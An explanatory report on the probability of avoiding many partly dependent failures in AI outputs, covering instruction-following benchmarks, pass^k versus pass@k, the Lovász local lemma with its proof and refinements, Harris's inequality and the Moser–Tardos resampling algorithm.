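# Avoiding many partly dependent failures at once in AI systems

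## Failure events and the two senses of joint failure

An AI system can fail in several ways in a single run. A language model may exceed a word limit, leave out a required sentence and reveal a password in the same answer. An agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, may also delete the wrong file. Developers usually want outputs with none of these failures, which is a stricter requirement than keeping each failure rare. How much stricter depends on whether the failures tend to occur together. The Lovász local lemma, a theorem from 1975, gives conditions under which some outcome avoids every event on a list of unwanted events, and later procedures find such an outcome by redrawing the faulty parts. Simpler procedures discard the whole faulty output and start again. All of these methods need a definition of each failure and a probability for it.

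### What counts as a failure event

A probability space consists of a set of possible outcomes and a rule that assigns probabilities to sets of outcomes. Here an outcome is everything that happens in one run of the system, such as the full text of an answer or the full record of an agent's actions. A failure event is the set of all outcomes in which one particular bad thing happens. An outcome can belong to several failure events at once, and most of what follows depends on how much these events overlap.

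A failure event must specify which outputs belong to it. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint without peer review, asked five language models to write short essays under 10 to 160 simultaneous rules, such as an exact closing sentence or a ban on exclamation marks, and used a program to check every rule. "The essay contains an exclamation mark" is a failure event, but "the essay is unhelpful" is not one until someone specifies which essays count as unhelpful. Two ways of deciding which outputs count can give quite different events. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, scored answers to prompts with five instructions each. The share of answers that followed all five was 57% according to their rule-based program and 82% according to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

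A failure event also has a probability whether or not anyone has seen it happen. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that an agent that never solved a task in the observed runs may still have some chance of solving it. Similarly, a failure that never occurred in testing may still have some chance of occurring.

### Where the randomness comes from

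Suppose a developer reports that an assistant leaks private data with probability 0.1. The figure can't be interpreted until the developer says what varies from one run to the next, and at least three things could vary.

One source of randomness in whether a model fails is token sampling. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token and the software picks one at random, so the same prompt can produce a leak on one run and a clean answer on another. A second source is the inputs. Users send different prompts, and even a model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt would fail on some share of them. The third is the training run. Retraining the model with a different random seed, or with the data in a different order, produces a somewhat different model. *Signal and Noise* (2025) plots seed noise and data-order noise separately for a suite of language-model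 benchmarks.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates sampling from inputs with a standard identity, the law of total variance. For a model's score on a randomly chosen question:

total variance = variance between questions of the average score + average over questions of the variance within a question

Variance between questions comes from differences in their difficulty, and variance within a question comes from the model answering it differently on different tries. Wang argues that the variance within questions is enough if only a fixed list of questions counts, as in a driving theory test with published questions. A claim about questions nobody has asked yet also requires the variance between questions.

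The difference is large in practice. Suppose an erratic assistant leaks with probability 0.1 on any prompt, independently for each answer, while a rigid assistant always leaks on one prompt in ten and never on the rest. Both show a leak rate of about 0.1 in a log with one answer per prompt, so we can't tell them apart from that log. If we draw five answers to one randomly chosen prompt, the chance that all five leak is 0.00001 for the erratic assistant and 0.1 for the rigid one. Drawing more answers makes it very unlikely that the erratic assistant leaks every time, but it doesn't help with the rigid one. The randomness can also come from the training run. If one training run in ten produced a model that always leaks and the rest produced models that never do, the probability of a leak over training runs would be 0.1, but users of the one released model would face a probability of either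 0 or 1.

Real models lie between the erratic and the rigid assistant. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied repeated attempts by the Pythia family of small language models on 128 mathematics problems. On a single problem with success probability p per attempt, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially, and the data fit this formula. Averaged over problems, the failure rate fell much more slowly, as a power of k, because a few problems with tiny success probabilities stayed unsolved after many attempts and came to dominate the average. For example, if success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that all k attempts fail is 1/(k + 1), or about 9% for ten attempts. For a single problem with p = 0.5, the chance that all ten fail is about 0.1%.

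So independence, too, depends on the source of randomness. Attempts at one fixed problem may well be independent, but attempts at a randomly drawn problem are not, because a failed attempt is evidence that the problem is hard, which makes the next failure more likely. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark that sets AI agents banking tasks, states that its figures can be read as probabilities for fresh attempts only if attempts are independent and identically distributed given the task and a fixed configuration.

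### Avoiding every failure, or avoiding total failure

"Joint failure" can mean two different things. Someone with ten rules for an essay wants none of them broken, because a single breach spoils the result. This report calls that goal joint avoidance, meaning that the outcome lies outside every failure event. When ten safeguards surround a dangerous system, however, nine can fail without disaster as long as one holds. The goal is then to prevent simultaneous failure, an outcome that lies inside every failure event.

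Reliability engineers make the same distinction between series and parallel systems. A chain is a series system, which fails when any one link breaks, whereas a bank of backup pumps is a parallel system, which fails only when every pump does. Researchers who test AI agents also make this distinction. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) uses both pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, and pass@k, the probability that at least one does. If each unsuccessful attempt is a failure event, pass^k is the probability of joint avoidance and pass@k is the probability of avoiding simultaneous failure.

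The choice of goal can change which model ranks first. In one setting of *Bank-World*, three models each attempted 25 tasks eight times. Grok solved 80% of the tasks at least once, Gemini 76% and Opus 68%. But Opus solved 24% of the tasks all eight times, Grok 4% and Gemini none. A user who can recognise a good answer and discard the others might reasonably choose Grok. Opus's consistency has some value for a bank that runs each task once and must accept the result, though the bank would also want to know the single-attempt success rate.

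The two measures can also be equal. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical work, reports that pass^3 equalled pass@3 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one class of tasks. That can only happen if, on each task in the class, all three attempts succeeded or all three failed.

### Ten events with the same probabilities

Suppose ten failure events each have probability 0.1. If they are independent, information about some of them never changes the probability of the others, so their probabilities multiply. The chance that none happens is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, and the chance that all ten happen is 0.1^10, or 10^-10. If they are perfectly correlated, either all ten happen or none do, so the chance that none happens is 0.9 and the chance that all ten happen is 0.1.

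| How the ten events are related | None happens | All ten happen |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.35 | 10^-10 |
| Mild shared cause | 0.54 | 0.00025 |
| Perfectly correlated | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Mutually exclusive | 0 | 0 |

In the row for a mild shared cause, one run in ten is difficult. Each event has probability 0.55 in a difficult run and 0.05 in any other run, and the events are independent given the type of run. Each event's overall probability is still 0.1, but total failure is about 2.5 million times as likely as it would be under independence, and the chance of a clean run rises from 0.35 to 0.54. In the last row, exactly one of the ten events happens in every run, so a clean run is impossible.

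The average number of failures per run is one in every row. Dependence only changes whether they arrive thinly spread or in heaps, and heaps are good for joint avoidance because they leave more runs untouched. With two events the trade is exact:

P(neither) = 1 − P(A) − P(B) + P(both)

If the probability of each of two failures stays the same, raising the chance that both happen raises the chance that neither happens by the same amount. Positive correlation therefore helps someone who wants every rule kept, but hurts someone who relies on at least one safeguard holding.

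Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 against ten layered techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, the probability that they all fail together is 10^-10, far lower than for the single technique. If their failures are perfectly correlated, that probability is 0.1, ten times higher than for the single technique. Independence is doubtful here because, according to evidence in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), separately written programs and different AI models fail on the same inputs more often than independence predicts.

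With more than two events, positive correlation makes it more likely that all of them are avoided when a single condition raises every event's chance together and the events are otherwise independent, as in the row for a mild shared cause. This does not hold for every kind of dependence. *Use of copula functions in error assessment* (2025) notes that for an arbitrary joint distribution, one cannot say in general whether a series system survives better or worse with dependent components than with independent ones, and the same is true of parallel systems.

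Looking at events two at a time can also mislead. The chapter *Lovász Local Lemma* gives an example with three fair coin tosses and, for each pair of coins, the event that the two match. Each event has probability 1/2, and any two of the events are independent, so every pairwise correlation is zero. At least two of the three coins must match, so the probability that none of the events happens is zero, compared with 1/8 if the events were fully independent. The probability that all three happen is 1/4, again compared with 1/8. Avoiding every event and avoiding all three at once are therefore both less likely than under full independence, which requires that no combination of facts about the other events changes an event's probability.

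### Two easy cases and the gap between them

*The Lovász Local Lemma* (Sason, 2026) opens with two situations in which the question of joint avoidance is easy to answer.

In one of them the probabilities are small enough that dependence does not matter. The union bound states that the chance of at least one event is at most the sum of the separate chances:

P(at least one of A₁, …, Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ)

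The inequality holds because an outcome that lies in three failure events is counted three times in the sum but only once on the left-hand side. If the sum is below 1, a failure-free outcome must exist. For example, ten events with probability 0.01 each leave at least a 0.9 chance of a run with no failures, however the events are related. At probability 0.1 each, the sum reaches 1 and the inequality no longer guarantees a failure-free outcome. No other argument from the separate probabilities alone could guarantee one, because ten mutually exclusive events can have those same probabilities, and then one of them occurs in every run.

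The bound also gives a minimum average failure rate per rule when we know how often at least one rule fails. In Eliav's experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 broke at least one rule in 76.2% of essays with 40 rules, so the average failure rate per rule must have been at least 0.762/40, or 1.9%. This minimum holds however the breaches were related.

Full independence is the other easy case. The chance that nothing goes wrong is then a product:

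P(none) = (1 − P(A₁)) × … × (1 − P(Aₙ))

This product is positive as long as no single event is certain, however many events there are. For a thousand independent events with probability 0.01 each, the probabilities sum to 10, which is far too large for the union bound to show that a failure-free outcome exists, but the product is about 0.00004. Anyone who ran such a system once would almost certainly see a failure. A failure-free outcome still exists, and the local lemma is about whether such outcomes exist.

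People often apply the product formula to language models without saying so. *SWE-IF* (2025), a test of coding models under several instructions at once, describes the chance of meeting every constraint as falling multiplicatively with each added instruction. Harada and colleagues tested how well multiplication predicts the joint rate, using six models from 2024. They first multiplied the rates at which a model followed each instruction on its own. For ten instructions, this prediction missed the true joint rate by 0.34 on average. When they instead used each instruction's success rate in prompts containing all ten, the average error fell to 0.02. A small error is easier to achieve when the joint rate is low, so this is weaker evidence for independence than it may appear. Most of the error in the first prediction came from using rates measured on single instructions. In a companion test on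 code, Gemini 1.5 Pro respected a limit on line length 99% of the time when that was the only style instruction, but 20% of the time alongside five others.

Something similar probably happened to Claude Sonnet 5. If the 80-rule essays had behaved like two independent blocks of 40 rules, about 6% of them, or nine out of 160, would have followed every rule, but none did. A longer prompt creates a new probability space, and probabilities measured with the shorter prompt need not hold in it.

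Most real lists of failures fit neither easy case. Imagine a report of a thousand paragraphs, where each paragraph contains an error with probability 0.01 and each error depends only on the two neighbouring paragraphs. The probabilities add up to 10, so the union bound can't show that an error-free report is possible, and the dependence between neighbours rules out the product formula. The local lemma proves that an error-free report is still possible, provided each event is unlikely enough for the number of others it depends on.

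## Weak dependence and the Lovász local lemma

The local lemma covers lists of failure events in which each event depends on only a few of the others. "Depends on only a few" needs a careful definition, because the lemma is false if we check the events two at a time and count the dependent pairs.

### Independence from a set of events

Events can be pairwise independent and still be impossible to avoid all at once. For example, with two fair coins, let the failure events be that the first coin shows heads, that the second coin shows heads, and that the two coins match. Each event has probability 1/2 and any two are independent, but avoiding the first two events requires two tails, which causes the third.

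The match event depends on parity, meaning whether the number of heads is even or odd. It is independent of each heads event because one coin gives no information about parity, but the two heads events together determine whether the coins match.

The chapter *Lovász Local Lemma* therefore uses a stronger notion. An event A is independent from a set of events if nothing we could learn about the whole set changes A's probability. That is, for every combination C of events in the set happening or not happening,

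P(A and C) = P(A) × P(C)

In the coin example, let A be the event that the coins match and C the event that neither coin shows heads. The left-hand side is 1/4 and the right-hand side is 1/8, so A is not independent of the set of the two heads events.

A set of m events has 2^m such combinations, which is over a million when m is 20. Checking them all against data is rarely practical, so people usually derive this kind of independence from how a system makes its random choices.

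### The dependency graph

A dependency graph has one point for each failure event and links between some of the points. Each event must be independent of the set of all other events not linked to it. An event's neighbours are the events linked to it, and the degree d is the largest number of neighbours any event has.

For the coins, a graph without links is not valid, even though each pair of events is independent. A graph that links the match to each of the heads events is valid, because the only unlinked pair is the two heads events, which are independent. Any two of the three possible links give a valid graph, so a list of events can have several. Adding a link to a valid graph keeps it valid, since the extra link only removes a requirement. We could therefore link every event to every other, but with n events the lemma would then require each probability to be at most 1/(en), where e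 is about 2.718. The union bound already works for any probability below 1/n, so the lemma is only worth using when a valid graph has few links.

Most applications get such a graph from independent random choices. If each failure event is determined by a few of the choices, a graph that links every two events that share a choice is always valid. For example, a program might draw each section of a report independently from a stock of drafts, and the failure events might be contradictions between adjacent sections. The event that sections 4 and 5 contradict each other shares a choice with only two others, the events for sections 3 and 4 and for sections 5 and 6, so d is 2. A language model that writes section 5 after reading section 4 does not draw its sections independently, so this construction doesn't apply to it without further argument.

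### How unlikely each event has to be

Erdős and Lovász (1975) needed the lemma for a colouring problem in *Problems and Results on 3-Chromatic Hypergraphs and Some Related Questions*. The problem is to colour points red or blue so that no set in a given collection is all one colour, where each set has ten points and sets may overlap. If the colours are chosen at random, a given set is all one colour with probability 1/512, so the union bound shows that a good colouring exists if there are fewer than 512 sets. Erdős and Lovász proved that all events can be avoided whenever 4pd ≤ 1, where p is the largest probability of any event and d is the largest number of links any event has to others. Two sets need a link only if they overlap, so a good colouring exists for any finite number of sets as long as each overlaps at most 128 others.

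Most textbooks now give a slightly better condition, the symmetric form of the lemma:

e p (d + 1) ≤ 1

If the condition holds, the probability that no event happens is above zero. The condition allows each ten-point set to overlap up to 187 others. For the report of a thousand paragraphs, where each paragraph has an error with probability 0.01 and d is 2, the left-hand side is about 0.08, so an error-free report is possible. It would still be possible with a million paragraphs, because the condition doesn't depend on the number of events.

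The general form allows every event its own probability. It asks for a number xᵢ for each event Aᵢ, at least 0 and below 1, such that

P(Aᵢ) ≤ xᵢ × ∏ (1 − xⱼ)

where the product runs over the neighbours Aⱼ of Aᵢ. If such numbers exist, then

P(no event happens) ≥ (1 − x₁) × (1 − x₂) × … × (1 − xₙ)

We can think of xᵢ as an upper bound on the probability of Aᵢ once we know that some of the other events did not happen. Knowing this can make Aᵢ more likely. In the coin example, learning that neither coin shows heads raises the probability of a match from 1/2 to 1. The condition requires P(Aᵢ) to be far enough below xᵢ to allow for such increases, and the gap must be larger when Aᵢ has more neighbours.

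Setting every xᵢ to 1/(d + 1) gives the symmetric form. The product over d neighbours is then (d/(d + 1))^d, which is always more than 1/e, so any p up to 1/(e(d + 1)) satisfies the general condition.

Another choice is to set xᵢ to twice P(Aᵢ). The chapter *Lovász Local Lemma* shows that this works whenever each event has probability below 1/2 and the probabilities of its neighbours add up to at most 1/4. This is like applying a union bound to each event's neighbours instead of to the whole list. It helps when the probabilities differ a lot. Suppose each stage of a long task has one common failure with probability 0.2 and twenty rare failures with probability 0.01 each. The common failure is linked to all twenty rare failures in its stage, and each rare failure is linked to the common failure and to four rare failures in its own or adjacent stages. The symmetric form must use p = 0.2 and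 d = 20, which gives 11.4, far above the limit of 1. But the probabilities of a common failure's neighbours add up to 0.2, and those of a rare failure's neighbours add up to 0.24. Both sums are below 1/4, so a run without failures exists however many stages the task has.

### The proof

Suppose the numbers xᵢ satisfy the general condition. Most of the work is to show that each xᵢ really is a ceiling, meaning that

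P(Aᵢ | no event in S happens) ≤ xᵢ

for every event Aᵢ and every set S of other events. The vertical bar means "given that". The proof is by induction on the size of S: it checks the claim for the empty set and then derives it for each size from the smaller sizes.

If S is empty, the claim is P(Aᵢ) ≤ xᵢ, which follows from the condition because every factor (1 − xⱼ) is at most 1.

Now take a larger set S and suppose that the claim holds for all smaller sets. Split S into two parts: N contains the neighbours of Aᵢ, and R contains the rest. If N is empty, Aᵢ is independent from S, so its probability is still P(Aᵢ), which is at most xᵢ. If N is not empty, the definition of conditional probability gives

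P(Aᵢ | none in S) = P(Aᵢ and none in N | none in R) / P(none in N | none in R)

The numerator is at most P(Aᵢ | none in R), because dropping the requirement about N cannot lower the probability. Since Aᵢ is independent of R, this equals P(Aᵢ). By the condition, the numerator is therefore at most xᵢ times the product of (1 − xⱼ) over all neighbours of Aᵢ.

To bound the denominator, we take the events in N one at a time. At each step, we assume that no event in R and no event already taken from N has happened. These events form a set smaller than S, so by induction the next event Aⱼ has probability at most its ceiling xⱼ, and the probability that it does not happen is at least 1 − xⱼ. Multiplying these bounds shows that the denominator is at least the product of (1 − xⱼ) over N, which is at least the product over all neighbours of Aᵢ.

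When we divide, the two products cancel and leave xᵢ. This proves the claim for S.

The last step goes through the whole list of events in the same way. A₁ does not occur with probability at least 1 − x₁. Given that A₁ does not occur, A₂ does not occur with probability at least 1 − x₂, and each later event is bounded similarly, given that none of the earlier ones occurs. Multiplying these bounds gives the lower bound in the lemma.

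Erdős and Lovász gave a shorter version of the division, using 1/(2d) as the ceiling for every event. Given the information about R, each of the at most d neighbours happens with probability at most 1/(2d). The union bound, which is useless for a long list of events, works well on this small neighbourhood and shows that the chance that any neighbour happens is at most 1/2. The denominator is then at least 1/2 and the numerator is at most 1/(4d), so the ratio is at most 1/(2d).

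The conditional probabilities in the proof are defined only if the conditions have positive probability, which is part of what the proof must establish. The induction establishes this as it goes along. Sason avoids the issue by proving the multiplied-out inequality P(Aᵢ and none in S) ≤ xᵢ × P(none in S), which makes sense even when P(none in S) is zero.

### Ten thousand events

Suppose a system's output has to satisfy 10,000 rules. It breaks each rule with probability 0.01, and the breaches have a dependency graph of degree 20. The probabilities add up to 100, so an average run has 100 failures and the union bound says nothing. But

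e × 0.01 × 21 ≈ 0.57

which is below 1. The local lemma applies, and some output satisfies all 10,000 rules.

The lemma also gives a lower bound on the chance that a single random run produces such an output. With every xᵢ equal to 1/21, the bound is (20/21)^10,000, or about 10^-212. A smaller value, 0.013, also satisfies the general condition and raises the bound to about 10^-57, but this makes no practical difference.

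The true chance of a run without failures can be much higher than the guarantee, but never high enough to make a random run safe. To see why, we can pick any event, cross out its neighbours, and repeat with the events that remain. Each step uses up at most 21 events, so we end up with at least 477 events that have no links among them. These are fully independent, so the chance that none of them happens is at most 0.99^477, or about 0.8%. At least about 99.2% of runs therefore contain a failure, whatever the other events do.

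An example shows how much the details of the dependence matter. Suppose the events are divided into groups of 21, with one group of four left over, and events depend on each other only within their group, so the maximum degree is 20.

| How the events behave | Chance of a run with no failures |
|---|---|
| All events in a group happen together | 0.8% |
| All 10,000 events are independent | 2 × 10^-44 |
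| At most one event in a group happens | 2 × 10^-49 |
| Guarantee from the lemma, xᵢ = 0.013 | 10^-57 |
| Guarantee from the lemma, xᵢ = 1/21 | 10^-212 |

The average number of failures is 100 in each of the top three rows. A developer who knows only p and d can't tell which of these rows applies.

The lemma proves that a good output exists, but it does not certify that a system is safe. A system that draws one output and uses it will almost certainly fail, and redrawing the whole output until it is good could take impractically long. Finding a good output requires a better procedure, such as redrawing only the parts that failed.

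### Shearer's limit

How far could a cleverer proof push the condition? The mathematician Joel Spencer asked for the largest threshold f(d) such that, if every event has a probability below f(d) and the graph has degree at most d, all events can be avoided. James Shearer found the exact answer in *On a problem of Spencer* (1985). The threshold is 1/2 for d = 1 and

f(d) = (d − 1)^(d − 1) / d^d

for larger d. As d grows, d × f(d) approaches 1/e, so no constant smaller than e in the symmetric form could work for every degree. Harvey and Vondrák (2017), in *Short proofs for generalizations of the Lovász Local Lemma*, trace the improvements from 1975 onwards. For d = 20 they look like this:

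| Condition | Largest p allowed when d = 20 |
|---|---|
| Erdős and Lovász: p ≤ 1/(4d) | 0.0125 |
| Symmetric form: p ≤ 1/(e(d + 1)) | 0.0175 |
| Spencer: p ≤ d^d/(d + 1)^(d + 1) | 0.0179 |
| Near-optimal form: p ≤ 1/(ed) | 0.0184 |
| Shearer's limit | 0.0189 |

Everything since the original version has gained about half as much again, and there is nothing left to gain from p and d alone.

Shearer also solved the problem for a specific graph. Consider three events in a chain, A–B–C, each with probability p, where B has links to both A and C, and A and C have no link. What is the worst they can do? They should overlap as little as the graph allows. A and C have to be independent, so they overlap with probability p². But B may avoid both of them completely. The chance that at least one event happens is then 3p − p², which leaves

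P(none) = 1 − 3p + p²

This is above zero until p reaches about 0.38. The union bound works only for p below 1/3, because it also covers the case where A and C never overlap, which the graph rules out.

For any graph, the formula is a sum over every set of events with no links among them, including the empty set. Each set contributes the product of its events' probabilities, with a minus sign if it has an odd number of events. In the chain, the empty set contributes 1, the three single events contribute −3p, and the pair A and C contributes p². Shearer's condition requires that this sum is not negative for any selection of events from the list. The sum for the whole list is then a lower bound on the chance that none of the events happens. The bound can't be improved because, as Harvey and Vondrák explain, there is always a worst arrangement of the events that attains it. In that arrangement,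 linked events never happen together. Failures are hardest to avoid when they overlap least, which is why mutually exclusive events did so badly in the table of 10,000 events.

As chains get longer, the limit on p falls from 0.38 towards 1/4, which is f(2). So in the report of a thousand paragraphs, up to a quarter of them could contain an error on average, and an error-free report would still be possible.

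The calculation is usually infeasible for a large, irregular graph. *Beyond the Lovasz Local Lemma* (2018) notes that Shearer's condition involves a separate condition for every set of events with no links among them. In the example with 10,000 events, the 477 unlinked events alone form 2^477 such sets.

A list of events that exceeds Shearer's limit may still be avoidable. Exceeding the limit means only that some events with the same graph and the same probabilities can't all be avoided. If the events in each group of 21 always happen together, for example, a run without failures exists even when p is 0.9. Sason reports that when independent random choices determine the events, the true limit is higher than Shearer's if the graph contains a ring of four or more events with no links across it, because independent choices can't produce the worst arrangement in such a ring. If the graph has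 no rings, the two limits are the same.

### Using the links between neighbours

The symmetric form counts an event's neighbours and ignores whether they have links to each other. Shearer's condition uses every link in the graph. Bissacot, Fernández and colleagues (2009), in *An Improvement of the Lovász Local Lemma via Cluster Expansion*, found a useful compromise. Their condition asks for a positive number yᵢ for each event such that

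P(Aᵢ) ≤ yᵢ / (sum over unlinked sets of the product of their y values)

where the sum runs over the sets made up of Aᵢ and its neighbours that have no links inside them, and the empty set contributes 1. The ordinary lemma has the same form if we write yᵢ for xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ), except that its sum runs over all sets of Aᵢ and its neighbours, linked or not. Leaving out the linked sets makes the denominator smaller and the permitted probability larger.

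Suppose each failure event depends on two random choices and each choice affects eleven events. Every event then has up to twenty neighbours, ten through each choice, and all events that share a choice are linked to each other. An unlinked set can therefore contain at most one neighbour from each group of ten. With every yᵢ equal to 0.1, the sum is at most 0.1 + (1 + 1)² = 4.1, so the condition permits p up to 0.1/4.1, or 0.0244. The symmetric form permits only 0.0175 for the same degree. The 0.0244 limit also exceeds Shearer's 0.0189 for d = 20, because Shearer's limit applies to all graphs of degree 20, including the worst case, in which neighbours have no links to each other.

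As Bissacot and colleagues point out, the improvement is largest when an event's neighbours are all linked to each other and disappears when none of them are. *Simple Local Computation Algorithms for the General Lovasz Local Lemma* (2018) describes cluster expansion as using the local density of the graph and Shearer's condition as using its global structure. The name "cluster expansion" comes from statistical physics, where the same sums describe a gas whose particles can't occupy neighbouring sites.

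This gain matters for AI systems if their failures cluster, for instance because many rules concern the same paragraph or file. A developer who knows that the rules cluster this way can tolerate a higher failure rate per rule and still be sure that an output with no failures exists.

### The lopsided version

The proof uses independence only once, to replace P(Aᵢ | none in R) with P(Aᵢ). It would also work if the conditional probability were lower than P(Aᵢ). The lopsided version of the lemma therefore requires only that ruling out any set of Aᵢ's non-neighbours never makes Aᵢ more likely. The rest of the lemma, including the lower bound, stays the same.

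Suppose ten people each write a report, and a program assigns the reports at random so that everyone reviews exactly one. A failure occurs when someone receives their own report, which has probability 1/10 for each person. Any two of these failures are positively correlated, because both happen with probability 1/90, compared with 1/100 under independence. An ordinary dependency graph therefore has to link every pair, so d is 9 and ep(d + 1) is about 2.7. The ordinary lemma doesn't apply because it requires this value to be at most 1.

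But if some people have not received their own reports, it is slightly less likely that another person has received theirs. The chapter *Lovász Local Lemma* proves this for random assignments in general. The lopsided graph therefore needs no links, and every xᵢ can equal 1/10. The lemma then guarantees a chance of at least 0.9^10, or about 0.35, that nobody reviews their own report. This is close to the exact figure of about 0.37 and large enough to be useful for a single run.

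Paul Erdős and Spencer introduced the lopsided version in 1991 for a harder assignment problem. They wanted to choose one cell from each row and each column of an n-by-n table of numbers so that all the chosen numbers differ. They proved this is possible if no number appears more than n/(4e) times, about 9% of n. Bissacot and colleagues raised this limit to about 10.5% by combining the lopsided version with cluster expansion.

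Harvey and Vondrák state a version with a weaker condition, which replaces P(Aᵢ) with any number pᵢ that bounds the probability of Aᵢ given that any selection of its non-neighbours did not happen. Exact independence is then unnecessary. In the example with 10,000 events, learning that some non-neighbours did not happen might raise an event's probability from 0.01 to 0.015. We would put 0.015 into the symmetric form, get 0.86, which is still below 1, and conclude that a clean output exists. The difficulty is justifying a bound that has to hold for every selection of non-neighbours.

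### Failures that rise and fall together

Failures are often positively associated, because a hard input or an overloaded server tends to cause many at once. Harris's inequality shows when this association makes avoiding all of them more likely than it would be if they were independent.

Suppose independent random quantities determine everything in a run, such as the difficulty of the request, the load on the server and some separate noise for each possible failure. Call a failure event increasing if raising any of these quantities can cause the failure but can never remove it. Harris's inequality states that any two increasing events A and B satisfy

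P(A and B) ≥ P(A) × P(B)

For a single quantity the proof takes a few lines. Draw the quantity twice, independently, and call the values u and v. Let a(u) be 1 if A happens at u and 0 if it doesn't, and define b(u) in the same way for B. Then

(a(u) − a(v)) × (b(u) − b(v)) ≥ 0

because whichever value is larger has A if the other has A, and has B if the other has B. The average of the left-hand side is 2P(A and B) − 2P(A)P(B), so this can't be negative either. With several quantities, we average over them one at a time and use the same argument at each step.

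The inequality also holds for two events that can only disappear as the quantities rise. "No failure in this set happens" is an event of that kind. We can therefore add the failures to the set one at a time, and at each step the chance of avoiding them all is at least what multiplication would give:

P(none) ≥ (1 − P(A₁)) × … × (1 − P(Aₙ))

Under the lopsided lemma, increasing events need no links between them, so the degree no longer matters and each event can have any probability below 1. If the 10,000 breaches are all increasing, a clean output exists even if every breach depends on every other. Intuitively, each breach goes away when the quantities are low enough, so they all go away when every quantity is low enough for all of them.

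In this case, the chance of a clean run is at least 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10^-44, which is the chance under independence. The true chance may be far higher if one difficult request causes most of the breaches. By the same inequality, simultaneous failure is at least as likely as under independence.

The assumption that all failures rise together is often false for rules about text. Suppose an answer must stay under a word limit and include every required item. A longer answer is more likely to break the limit and less likely to omit something. If length drives both failures, the inequality is reversed, and the chance of avoiding both is at most the product of the chances of avoiding each. In the worst case, every answer is either too long or incomplete. An assistant that must refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones may face a similar conflict if a single threshold for caution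 controls both kinds of mistake. Failures that trade off against each other need a link in the graph, even in the lopsided version of the lemma.

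## Redrawing only the parts that failed

The local lemma proves that a failure-free output exists but gives no way to find it. József Beck found the first efficient search method in 1991, but it needed events with far fewer neighbours than the lemma allows. In the problem of colouring points so that no set is all one colour, the lemma allows a set of 48 points to overlap about 5 × 10^13 others, and Beck's method allowed about two. *A constructive proof of the Lovász Local Lemma* (Moser, 2008) lists later improvements by Noga Alon and Aravind Srinivasan, which raised the number to about 64 and then about 4,000, and presents a method that raised it to about 9 × 10^12. *A constructive proof of the general Lovász Local Lemma* (Moser and Tardos, 2009) gives a procedure that works under the lemma's general condition, provided that independent random variables determine the events.

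### The procedure

Suppose a system's output is built from independent random variables, and each failure event depends on only a few of them. Two events are neighbours if they share a variable. The Moser–Tardos algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw every variable at random.
2. Check for failure events. If none happens, return the output.
3. Otherwise pick any event that happens, draw all of its variables again, keep the rest, and go back to step 2.

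A small logical formula shows how this works. Seven variables, a to g, are each true or false with probability 1/2, and three clauses must all hold:

- Clause 1: a or b or c
- Clause 2: (not c) or d or e
- Clause 3: (not e) or f or g

A clause fails only when all three of its parts are false, so each failure event has probability 1/8. Clause 2 shares c with clause 1 and e with clause 3. One possible run looks like this:

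| Stage | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | Failing clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draw | F | F | F | F | F | F | T | 1 |
| After redrawing a, b, c | F | F | T | F | F | F | T | 2 |
| After redrawing c, d, e | F | F | T | F | T | F | T | none |

The first redraw repaired clause 1 and broke clause 2, because c became true. The second redraw could have broken clause 1 again by making c false. A redraw can therefore leave as many failures as before, or more, and it isn't obvious that the procedure ever stops.

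### Why it stops

Moser and Tardos bound the number of redraws by asking what must have gone wrong earlier for each redraw to be necessary.

We can imagine that each variable starts with an endless list of independent random values. The first draw uses the first entry on every list, and each redraw of a variable uses the next entry on its list. This doesn't change how the procedure behaves, but it lets us say exactly which random values caused each failure.

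We can explain any redraw with a tree, called a witness tree. The redrawn event goes at the root. We then go backwards through the earlier redraws. If an earlier event is the same as an event already in the tree, or a neighbour of one, we attach it below the deepest such event. Otherwise we skip it. In the example, the tree for the second redraw has clause 2 at the root and clause 1 below it.

The chance that a particular tree ever appears is at most the product of the probabilities of the events in it. For the tree in the example, that product is 1/8 × 1/8, or 1/64. Clause 1 failed because of the first entries for a, b and c. Clause 2 failed because of the second entry for c and the first entries for d and e. These are six different entries, so the two failures are independent. The same holds for every tree. To find which entry of a variable an event used, we count the events deeper in the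 tree that contain that variable and add one. We can therefore work out from the tree alone which entries caused each failure, and no entry is used twice.

Each redraw of an event A has a different tree, because the tree for A's nth redraw contains A n times. The expected number of redraws of A is therefore at most the sum over all possible trees with A at the root, where each tree adds the product of the probabilities of the events in it.

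There are infinitely many such trees, so we still need to show that the sum is finite. Moser and Tardos do this by growing trees at random. Start with A. Below every event B in the tree, consider B itself and each of its neighbours, and add each one as a child with probability equal to its number x from the lemma's general condition. The chance of growing exactly the tree τ is

P(τ) = (1 − x_A)/x_A × ∏ x'_B

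where the product runs over the events B in the tree, and x'_B is x_B times (1 − x_C) for every neighbour C of B. The lemma's condition says exactly that P(B) ≤ x'_B. So the product of event probabilities for τ is at most x_A/(1 − x_A) times P(τ). The random process grows only one tree, so the chances P(τ) add up to at most 1, and

expected redraws of A ≤ x_A/(1 − x_A)

In the formula above, every x can be 1/5. The bound is then 1/4 for each clause, or 0.75 redraws in total.

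Moser presented a different proof at a conference in 2009. *Moser's Method of Bounding a Program Loop* (2009), a blog post about the talk, describes the proof as an apparently new way to show that a program stops. *The Constructive Lovasz Local Lemma* (Valiant, 2019) explains the argument for formulas whose clauses each have k variables and share variables with at most 2^(k − 3) other clauses. The procedure starts from a fixed assignment, and after each redraw it repairs any clauses that the redraw broke before moving on to others.

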